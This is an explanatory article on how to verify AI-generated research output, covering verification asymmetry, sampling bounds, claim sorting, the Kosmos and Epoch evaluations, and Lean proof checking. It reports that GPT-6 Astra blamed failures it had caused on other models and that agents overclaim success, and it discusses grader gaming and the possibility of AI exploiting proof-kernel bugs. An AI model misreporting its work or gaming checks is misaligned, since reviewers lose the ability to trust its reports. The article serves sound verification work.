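# Verifying AI-generated analysis in research: which answers can be checked, which need interpretation, and how much human review each needs

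## What makes an answer checkable

Verifying AI-generated analysis means deciding whether to accept an AI system's research output, such as a proof, a program, a statistical result, a batch of labels, a literature summary, or a written conclusion. Some of this output is wrong, and the wrong parts often read as fluently as the rest. The effort needed to find them depends heavily on the kind of output, and can be almost unrelated to the effort of producing it.

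A calculation from September 2026 shows how much harder an answer can be to find than to check. RSA numbers are challenge problems for gauging the security of RSA encryption, and each is the product of two large primes (Cook, *New RSA number factored*). Anyone who recovers the primes behind a key can read the messages it protects, which is why progress on factoring makes people nervous, according to Scientific American. On September 19, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number with the company's AI model, Claude, which he used to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second record in 16 days and that it ran on idle GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one processor working for 30 years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI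 Crack RSA Encryption?*). The 2020 record, for a smaller number, took roughly 2,700 core-years on tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

Checking the result takes one multiplication. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors, which a laptop can multiply in far less than a second. A reader can check the last six digits by hand. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, which multiply to 286,485,269,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 269391. That match proves little by itself, but the full product shows whether the factors are correct, whatever the reader thinks of Weis, Claude or the software.

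Other claims about the same run are harder to check. Multiplying the factors does not confirm the figure of 30 GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, lists the factors as verified and the computing time as reported by its source. Its operators also estimate that a 2048-bit key would take about 35 billion times as much work, which they state is an extrapolation from a formula for how the algorithm scales.

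Suppose a researcher gives an AI system forty years of survey data and asks why people in some country marry later than their parents did. The system fits a model and answers that housing costs caused the change. The researcher can recompute the association between rents and age at marriage, but that doesn't confirm that housing costs were the cause. Education, wages and attitudes changed over the same decades, and nobody can observe the same period with lower housing costs, so two competent demographers could accept every number and still disagree about the cause.

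### Ground truth, verifiers and specifications

*Ground truth* is a correct answer, or a standard everyone accepts, that someone can compare an output against. A *verifier* is any procedure or person that accepts or rejects an output, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a rerun of the analysis or a trained reader. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the output should do or show.

The specification for RSA-896 is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number. Multiplication is the verifier, and the published number is the ground truth. The marriage question has no such specification, because "why" leaves open what counts as a cause, how much of the delay the cause must account for, and which rival explanations the analysis must rule out. The answer about housing is an *interpretive claim*, a statement about what results mean that goes beyond the data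 themselves, and its only available verifier is a person who knows the field.

Even a good verifier answers only the question it is given, so a reviewer has to ask separately whether the analysis was done correctly and whether it answers the researcher's question. MIDAS's *Validation and Interpretation of AI-Assisted Analysis*, a chapter of an online handbook on using AI in research, makes much the same distinction between validation (did the analysis work correctly?) and interpretation (what does the result mean?), and recommends validating first.

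A correct analysis can easily fail the second question. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, has a correctly calculated accuracy of 92%. If 92% of the cases belong to one category, a program that always guesses that category would score the same, so the accuracy is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything. Similarly, a model can show that rents predict age at marriage without showing that rents affect it.

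Failures of the first kind can also occur without an error message. The MIDAS chapter describes an imaginary brain-imaging study of children's language in which the code runs without error, the statistics pass, and the right hemisphere shows stronger activity than the left. Decades of research have found the opposite pattern in most right-handed people, so a reviewer who knows the subject would reasonably suspect a mistake in the analysis. But a reviewer who is suspicious only of surprising results will miss mistakes that produce expected ones.

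### Asymmetry of verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei (2025) uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe tasks that, like the RSA example or a sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. Some tasks have hardly any asymmetry. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means doing the addition again, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing a new one. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Literature summaries and written conclusions, like essays, may take longer to check than to write, and an AI system that writes them in seconds widens that gap.

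Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify in the sense that matters for training:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions from worse to better, as well as pass or fail them.

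Factoring meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, because a pair of numbers either multiplies to the target or doesn't. The marriage question does not meet the first condition.

These properties matter to Wei because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Anyone who can score solutions automatically can train a model this way. Wei therefore proposes "verifier's law", which holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to solve it. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses and checks on a large scale, which suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view in a November 2025 passage reproduced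 by Willison (2025). Karpathy calls verifiability the most predictive feature of a task under the new way of programming, because it determines how much an AI can practise.

The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for the law is thinner than it looks. Wei points out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few scores for the tasks on which the law predicts slow progress. A model's success rate on problems with answer keys therefore gives reviewers poor evidence of its reliability on questions without them. When a check is noisy, training against it also risks *grader gaming*, in which a model satisfies the check without doing what the check was meant to test.

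Wei's most useful point for a researcher is that people can make an answer easier to check than to produce by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes grading a competition problem trivial. Tests with ample coverage let someone judge any number of submitted programs quickly, without the tedium of reading the code for mistakes. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps less with the request "name a Dutch soccer player", because a correct answer may be missing from the list. This preparation is most worthwhile when many outputs share one key. For a one-off analysis, making the key may take as much work as the analysis itself. MIDAS recommends a form of preparation that takes less work, which is to write down the expected result and the reasons for expecting it before running anything, then look into any mismatch.

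### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wei's example of a website like Instagram is more doubtful than the others. Wei writes that building such a site takes a team of engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can verify that photographs load, but a site that works properly must also keep passwords secure, and few laypeople could check that.

The belief that checking is easier than doing often draws on the P versus NP problem in computer science. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) summarizes this problem in one sentence, as the question of whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can verify in polynomial time. Polynomial time means, roughly, that the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger. The question remains open, but the answer is widely expected to be no, which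 would mean that some solutions are far harder to find than to check.

Critics on LessWrong, a forum with long-running debates about AI risk, object that the evidence from NP supports a weaker conclusion than people draw from it. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so it can't show that checking is easier than solving in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder. A programmer needs only seconds to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops. RSA numbers are a less extreme example. Making a number with exactly two large prime factors takes one multiplication, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two. If they also receive the primes, they can check it easily.

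Several replies build on that last step. One is that a reviewer only has to judge the program submitted, not every possible program, and can send it back with a request for a simpler one or a proof. Another is that finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one that somebody else has pointed out is usually easy, so an AI system could look for errors while a person checks the ones it reports. The critics answer that confirming bugs, however many, doesn't show that none remain. They add that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch everything.

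*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, uses everyday cases to argue strongly against the view that verifying solutions is generally easy, which the author guesses is the view of alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its examples of things that are hard to verify include which fridge best serves a buyer's own long-term values, whether the main result of a single biology paper is basically correct, and whether a contractor's code does what the client wanted without security holes. Formal verification tools exist for code, but expressing the client's wishes precisely enough to use them can take as much work as writing the code.

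One commenter replied that a buyer with limited time needs a fridge that improves their life, even if more research would have found a better one. Another observed that the fridge question isn't a hard problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody has described a computation that would solve it, however slow. That seems right, and it means the trouble is that the question lacks a specification. A third commenter distinguished outputs that a reviewer is unsure about, and can reject or query, from outputs that the reviewer feels sure about but has misread. The commenter thinks the second kind is rare with a good reviewer, but this needs to be measured.

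The objection shows that checking is not always easier than doing. It matters less when reviewers can reject work submitted without supporting evidence, and most when someone claims that a large piece of work contains no errors.

### The range of checks

Verifiers differ in how easily a wrong output can pass them. The table lists them in order, starting with those that are hardest for a wrong output to pass.

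| Check | What the reviewer does | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact certificate | Confirms the answer with a short calculation, such as multiplying two factors | Very little, if the specification is right |
| Formal proof | Runs a program that checks every logical step | The theorem may differ from the one the researcher had in mind |
| Tests | Runs the output on chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers | Behaviour on all other inputs |
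| Rerun | Executes the same code on the same data | Any fault in the code, the data or the analytic choices, because the rerun repeats it |
| Reference sample | Compares the AI's answers with careful human judgments on a random part of the output | Errors too rare to turn up in the sample, and errors in the human judgments |
| Expert judgment | Reads the work and decides | Whatever the expert overlooks or wrongly believes |

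An *analytic choice* is a decision that competent people could make differently, such as which cases to exclude. A *reference sample* is a random subset of the AI's output that people have judged carefully and that serves as ground truth for the rest.

Some of this order is open to dispute. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, considers it mistaken and harmful to rank informal reasoning about a program above testing it. People have based that ranking on the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing is hopelessly inadequate because it can reveal bugs but can't establish their absence. Dijkstra's logic is sound, but it applies at least as much to reading code, which can't establish the absence of bugs either and leaves nothing that another person can run. The order also assumes that every check addresses the same claim, but a formal proof of the wrong theorem is less useful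 than an expert's reading of the right one.

### What a clean sample shows

For outputs that come in large numbers, such as labels or extracted figures, the strength of a sample follows from a short calculation. Let q be the *error rate*, the share of outputs that are wrong before any review. A case drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − q. If the reviewer draws n cases independently, all of them are sound with probability

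(1 − q)^n

and this is the chance that the errors escape the check entirely. With an error in one case out of a hundred, a spot check of 20 cases finds nothing 82% of the time. A check of 300 finds nothing only 4.9% of the time.

Reviewers usually need the reverse: after n clean checks, how high could the error rate still be? By the usual convention, a rate stops being plausible when it would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The limit therefore solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

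q ≈ 3/n.

If a reviewer checks 30 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 cases the limit falls to 1%, and with 3,000 it falls to 0.1%. For n cases, the range from zero to 3/n is a *95% interval*, the range of error rates compatible with what the reviewer saw. The interval doesn't mean that the true rate is probably near the top, and the 3/n rule applies only when the sample contains no errors.

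The rule requires a random sample. Checking the first 300 rows of a file, or the 300 that look most interesting, does not support the same conclusion about the rest. The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that a review catches. If it is only one half, 300 checks that find no errors are still consistent with an error rate of up to 2%. An error that remains after review is an *escaped error*.

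Sampling also works better for collections of separate items than for arguments whose steps depend on each other. A wrong label in a dataset of 200 barely changes the dataset, but a single error in a 200-step proof can leave the theorem unproved. A reader who checks 50 of those steps at random has a 75% chance of missing it.

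## Sorting the claims in an AI-written report

AI systems usually deliver an analysis as a few pages of prose that mix claims needing different checks. One sentence may contain a number that a reviewer can test by recalculating it, a statement about another paper, and an explanation that neither the recalculation nor the paper could confirm. So before choosing a verifier, the reviewer has to split the report into single claims and label each one by what could show it to be false.

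Three labels cover most reports:

- *Computation*: a calculation on the data could show the claim to be false.
- *Source*: the document that the report cites for the claim could show it to be false.
- *Interpretation*: neither could do so alone, and someone who knows the field has to judge the claim.

### A worked example

Suppose the system that analysed the survey of marriage ages submits this paragraph, which is fictional, including its figures and its source:

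> (1) The analysis covers 18,400 people who first married between 1980 and 2019. (2) Their average age at marriage rose from 24.1 in 1980 to 30.3 in 2019. (3) The national statistics office reported the same trend in three neighbouring countries in 2014. (4) The rise was largest, at 7.9 years, in the regions where rents grew fastest, because couples there could not afford their own home. (5) Education played only a minor role. (6) Lower rents would therefore bring the age at marriage back down.

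Sentence 4 needs to be split because one part could be true while the other is false. The rise may well have been largest where rents grew fastest, but those regions may also have the most universities, and people there may have married late because they studied for longer. Sentence 2 contains two averages but doesn't need splitting, because the same short calculation tests both. A reviewer can stop splitting when a single check would settle the whole claim.

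| Claim | Label | What could show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The analysis covers 18,400 people | Computation | Counting the people in the data |
| 2. The average age rose from 24.1 to 30.3 | Computation | Recalculating both averages |
| 3. The statistics office reported the same trend elsewhere | Source | Reading the 2014 report |
| 4a. The rise was largest, at 7.9 years, where rents grew fastest | Computation | Recalculating the rise for each region |
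| 4b. Couples there married later because they could not afford a home | Interpretation | A demographer's case for a better explanation |
| 5. Education played only a minor role | None until someone rewrites it | Depends on what "role" means |
| 6. Lower rents would bring the age down | Interpretation | A demographer's case against 4b, or against the step from 4b to 6 |

Sentence 5 has no label because its meaning is unspecified. It could mean that adding education to the statistical model barely changes the estimate for rents, which is a computation anyone with the data can test, or that longer schooling did not cause people to marry later, which is an interpretation. The reviewer should ask which meaning was intended, and be wary if it was the computation but sentence 6 depends on the interpretation.

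The label on sentence 3 means only that a reviewer can read the 2014 report to check whether the statistics office wrote what the system attributes to it. The report could still be wrong, even if the system cites it accurately. Citing a source for an interpretation also doesn't make it a source claim. If the system had cited the same report for 4b, the reviewer could confirm that the office blamed rents in three other countries, but would still have to judge whether rents were to blame in this one.

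The analysis behind sentence 1 includes only people who married, and a competent demographer might also want to account for those who never did. A recount won't reveal this analytic choice, because the figure of 18,400 can be exactly right either way. When a reviewer notices a choice like this, it helps to list it separately and note which later claims depend on it.

The reviewer can also use dependencies to decide where to start. Sentence 6 relies on 4b, so if 4b is wrong there is no reason to spend time on 6. If 4b is right, the reviewer still has to judge 6 separately, because couples who have got used to marrying at 30 may not go back to 24 when rents fall.

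Sorting covers only the claims that appear in the report. If the system tried four models and wrote up only one, the other three will not be on the list, and the reviewer has to ask about them separately.

### Accuracy by type of claim in Kosmos reports

The labels matter partly because AI systems make mistakes more often in some kinds of claim than in others. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy separately for three types of claim that closely match the labels. Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses before writing reports on its findings. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in a report links to a publication or to a notebook, a file containing code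 and its results.

The team sorted 102 statements from three reports by whether they came from a data analysis, the literature, or a synthesis of the two. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They could read the report for context, but they did not see the code or cited papers behind the statements, so they had to find their own evidence. Overall, they judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

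| Type of statement | What the experts did | Judged accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Ran their own analysis of the same data | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74 to 92% |
| Literature | Searched the scientific literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64 to 92% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36 to 77% |

Mitchener and colleagues report the results for each type as percentages. The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that produce all three percentages and add up to 102 statements.

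The intervals require a different calculation from the 3/n rule, which applies only to samples without errors. Suppose the true accuracy is p. The share of accurate statements in a random sample of n will then usually fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p, and will do so about 95% of the time when n is large. The interval contains every value of p for which the observed share falls inside that range. Take the 19 synthesis statements. If the true accuracy were 30%, the formula gives about 21 percentage points, so samples would mostly fall between 9% and 51%. The observed 57.9% is outside that range, which rules out 30%. If the true accuracy were 70%, samples would mostly fall between 49% and 91%, so 70% remains possible. Repeating this for every value of p gives the interval from 36 to 77%.

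There are too few synthesis statements to put much weight on the exact figure of 57.9%. The gap between data analysis and synthesis is more reliable. If the two types were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. For literature and synthesis, the probability is about 10%, so that gap could more easily be due to chance.

These calculations treat the 102 statements as independent, but statements in the same report share a dataset and often an analysis, so one mistake can make several of them wrong. The intervals are therefore too narrow.

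### What the experts' verdicts mean

The experts followed a different rule for each type of statement, which affects how a reader should use the percentages. For data analysis, the numbers did not have to match exactly as long as the expert's own analysis supported the central idea. For synthesis, the experts were told to assume the report's results were correct, do no analysis, and judge only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from those results.

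The 57.9% therefore measures the quality of the reasoning from results to conclusions, and leaves out conclusions that fail because the underlying results are wrong. As a rough illustration, if a conclusion depends on one data result, and errors in the result and the inference are independent, the chance that both are sound is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%. A conclusion that depends on several results would be less likely to be sound.

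One of the refuted data statements came from a study of mouse brains. Kosmos had reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, and the share of polyunsaturated fats in one class of membrane lipids. The expert reanalyzed the data from scratch, found a weak correlation that was not statistically significant, and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice. Rerunning the Kosmos notebook would probably have repeated the mix-up.

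One refuted literature statement shows why statements should be split into separate claims before they are labelled. It said that carnosine binds certain metals, which the expert accepted. It also said that carnosine has specialised roles at the cell membrane and removes a particular group of harmful by-products, for which the expert found little support. Experts were instructed to refute a statement if any part was obviously wrong, so the whole statement counted as one error. If the team had split it, the claim about metals would have counted as accurate. Two studies that split the same report differently can therefore find different accuracy rates per claim.

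In the example of a refuted synthesis statement, Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes as an adaptation to cold. The polyunsaturated share was 31.0% in mice whose bodies had cooled and 30.0% in mice that the researchers had kept warm. Untreated mice had 30.6%, which did not differ significantly from either. The expert accepted the numbers but doubted that so small a change would matter to a membrane, and noted that the result for the untreated mice counted against Kosmos's conclusion. The expert also wrote that there was not enough information to decide. So "refuted" here includes some conclusions that may be true but that the evidence does not support. A research report needs to leave out or tone down those conclusions too.

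Mitchener and colleagues think the system probably scored low on synthesis because it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also report that evaluators found it tended to overstate its claims. A report can have either fault even when every calculation in it is reproduced exactly.

The experts refuted 21 statements: 8 data analysis, 5 literature and 8 synthesis. Although synthesis statements had the highest error rate, a reviewer who checked only those would have missed 13 of the 21 errors, because data and literature statements were much more numerous. In an average Kosmos report, each account of a discovery contains 25 claims. If those claims have the same mix and accuracy as the sample, about five are wrong: two of the roughly 13 data claims, one of the seven literature claims and two of the five syntheses. Most of these errors are in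 claims that someone can test against data or a document, so the labels are mainly useful for choosing how to check each claim.

Edison Scientific developed Kosmos, ran this evaluation and chose the three reports, which it describes as representative. The company had an interest in a high score, although it published an unflattering figure for synthesis, and outside researchers have since audited the system in radiation biology. The team also clarified some statements that experts had found malformed or incomplete before asking for a final verdict. An ordinary reader could not count on such help. The models behind Kosmos date from 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date for the best systems of late 2026. The difference in error rates between types of claim may have persisted, and tests with newer models offer some evidence on that.

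### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether AI can do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

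Epoch scored the work against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading open-ended work, based on what it would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. According to the paper, if a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

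The 65% rubric score measures the share of criteria met, so it isn't comparable with the 79.4% accuracy rate for Kosmos. An output can meet 65% of the criteria without making a false statement, and one that meets 90% can still get the main conclusion wrong. Some criteria also concern house style. Fable 5.1 lost marks in graphic design for a cluttered chart, which is a fault in a publication but doesn't make a finding untrue.

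The leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Mantell and Stewart note that models with downloadable weights struggled even with the clearly defined tasks, so a reviewer can't assume that data analysis is reliable from every model.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could process or produce in a run. It set the limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do, although a flaw in its own set-up had caused them.

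A sentence reporting this result would need the same division as the one about rents. The computation, "In 22% of runs the model gave no answer," is true. A reviewer who confirmed it by recounting the runs might feel reassured, but the recount would not test the interpretation, "The models were not capable of the task," which is false or at least unsupported. To test that, the reviewer could ask what else might produce an empty answer, look at the budget, and rerun the failed cases with a higher one. Some interpretations become testable once somebody names a rival explanation and works out where the two would predict different results. In the marriage example, comparing regions with similar levels of education but different rents would help, though it would settle less because nobody can rerun the forty years.

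Another Epoch test shows why readers should not rely on a system's account of its own success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", tested whether AI agents could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

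In November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high place on that index therefore does not guarantee that a model's work can be sent out without correction.

However, the published averages understate what the models can do across all of Epoch's work. Before the October results came out, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing a task that AI can already do lowers the average score.

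The tests are also small. The October round had 11 tasks with one attempt per model, all from a single organisation whose staff wrote the standard and judged the work. That is too little evidence to estimate an error rate for interpretations in fields such as epidemiology or history. But Epoch and Edison Scientific used different models, tasks and grading methods, and both found that AI systems did worse at interpreting results than at producing them. For now, a reviewer has reason to expect more errors per claim among interpretations, and should revise that expectation task by task, as Epoch did with its charts.

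## Checking a proof

Mathematics has a verifier that most other fields lack. A program can check every step of a proof written in a computer-readable language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Any interesting proof has too many steps at that level for a person to check, so mathematicians use programs called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean.

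A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. A person or an AI system can write a proof and leave many small steps for Lean to fill in. Lean expands the proof into an explicit chain of steps and passes it to the *kernel*, a program that tests each step against the rules of Lean's logic. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof before anyone considers it sound. The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, no matter how unreliable the proof's author is. Proofs can cite Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's figures.

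Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal language by hand. Translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, over 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

Nobody has to read 13 million lines to find out whether the theorem is true. A reviewer reads the argument of an ordinary proof, but can leave the argument of a formal proof to the kernel. The reviewer then reads the statement, along with the definitions it uses, to check that it is the theorem the author claims. No program can confirm that the statement is the right one. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, makes this point about Lean, which can establish that a statement has a proof but not that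 it is the statement somebody intended.

The claim that Lean has checked a proof can therefore mean several things. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask before believing it, particularly if an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
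4. Is the proof valid?

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean definition that looks like this theorem. In ordinary notation it reads:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

The definition compiles, but in Lean zero is a natural number. If a, b and c are all zero and n is 3, both sides equal zero, so the statement is false. To fix it, the author has to require that a, b and c be greater than zero.

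This mistake could not lead to a false claim of success, because a false statement has no valid proof. Misstatements that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose someone repairing the definition also typed the conditions n ≥ 3 and n < 3. No number meets both, so the statement would be true only because it applies to nothing. The kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof of it.

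A theorem's name doesn't guarantee what the theorem states. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. An author can even redefine the natural numbers or their basic operations, so that a line looks exactly like Fermat's theorem but means something else.

One way to find such mistakes is to try cases with known answers. In the Fermat example, a reviewer who tries zero and a few small numbers will see the problem at once. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, which includes easy special cases and known variants because a disproof of an easy case suggests that one of the definitions is wrong. The risk of misstatement also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of AI attempts at conjectures about integer sequences, rates the risk as relatively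 low for these conjectures because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations.

The Riemann hypothesis involves less elementary objects, but it was already precisely stated before the proof was released. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the two-line statement from Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s equals −2(n + 1) for some natural number n, or s equals 1.

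The exceptions need the same care as the zero in Fermat's theorem. The hypothesis excludes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6, …, and since n starts at 0, the formula needs n + 1 to start the list at −2. At s = 1 the zeta function has no finite value, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement leaves that point out. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted these details, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Neither Alpöge nor the AI had to write the specification for their own work.

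Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state some famous problems. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's formal statement comes from the AI-written library Tau Ceti, in a file that imports over 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. When Buzzard wrote the post, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully.

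Buzzard, on Xena, considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a list, so if a wrong definition left a group off, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But a definition that wrongly let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker than the real one, and the weaker theorem could still have a proof. Someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

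Most mathematicians would be checking something smaller, such as the formal version of their own paper. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) reports being able to do this confidently after about 10 hours of Lean classes, despite having limited programming experience and probably being the worst student in the class. But an author checking their own theorem has an advantage over an outside reviewer, who must first work out what the theorem was meant to state.

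### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

Code compiles when Lean can process all of it without errors. Compiling a small project takes one command. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and he told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that even on this machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles and could in theory delete a reviewer's files.

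On the day the Riemann proof was released, Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, reported that all 175,187 of its modules compiled. By the next day, dozens of people had reported the same result. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an AI agent from the company whose AI had helped to find the proof. The result doesn't depend on the agent's opinion, though, because Sutherland published the files and commands, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. The fastest check takes under four minutes on 64 processor threads.

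Lean code can compile even when the proof has gaps. The keyword *sorry* stands in for a missing proof, and authors can declare an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof even if it is false. A reviewer can use Lean to list every axiom a theorem depends on. A complete proof should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and Sutherland confirmed this for the Riemann proof.

A reviewer can use a tool called comparator to check whether the code proves the right statement. The reviewer writes the statement in a separate file, with *sorry* in place of the proof. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, converts the proof into plain data, and checks that its theorem matches the one in the reviewer's file. This defeats tricks such as redefining the natural numbers, because the reviewer's file never uses the submitted definitions. Lean's developers recommend comparator for any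 proof that might be malicious, and they include unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement.

### Is the proof valid?

Every check described so far relies on the kernel, and in July 2026 the kernel turned out to have a serious bug. Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has found a number for which this fails. Kumar's code contained no *sorry*, and Lean accepted it.

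De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel dropped certain unused parameters of a data type before checking them, so an invalid expression there could go undetected. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, a statement from which anything follows. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

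Reviewers already guarded against such bugs by running the proof through a second checker written by other people. But the main one, nanoda, had also accepted Kumar's proof, because the version in use was a week old and contained an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), the original developer of Isabelle, a rival proof assistant, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. *Why is it all in the kernel?* argues that systems like Lean put too much into their kernels.

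Two days later, De Moura reported that an OpenAI system specializing in cybersecurity had searched Lean's kernel and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. A second checker therefore does add protection, as long as reviewers use the current version. The Collatz proof got through only because two programs each had a different bug.

Such bugs worry people more now that AI systems write so many proofs. A system under pressure to produce something that compiles might exploit a bug if that is easier than proving the theorem, which is a form of grader gaming. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless asked to, but AI systems had become very good at finding the bugs.

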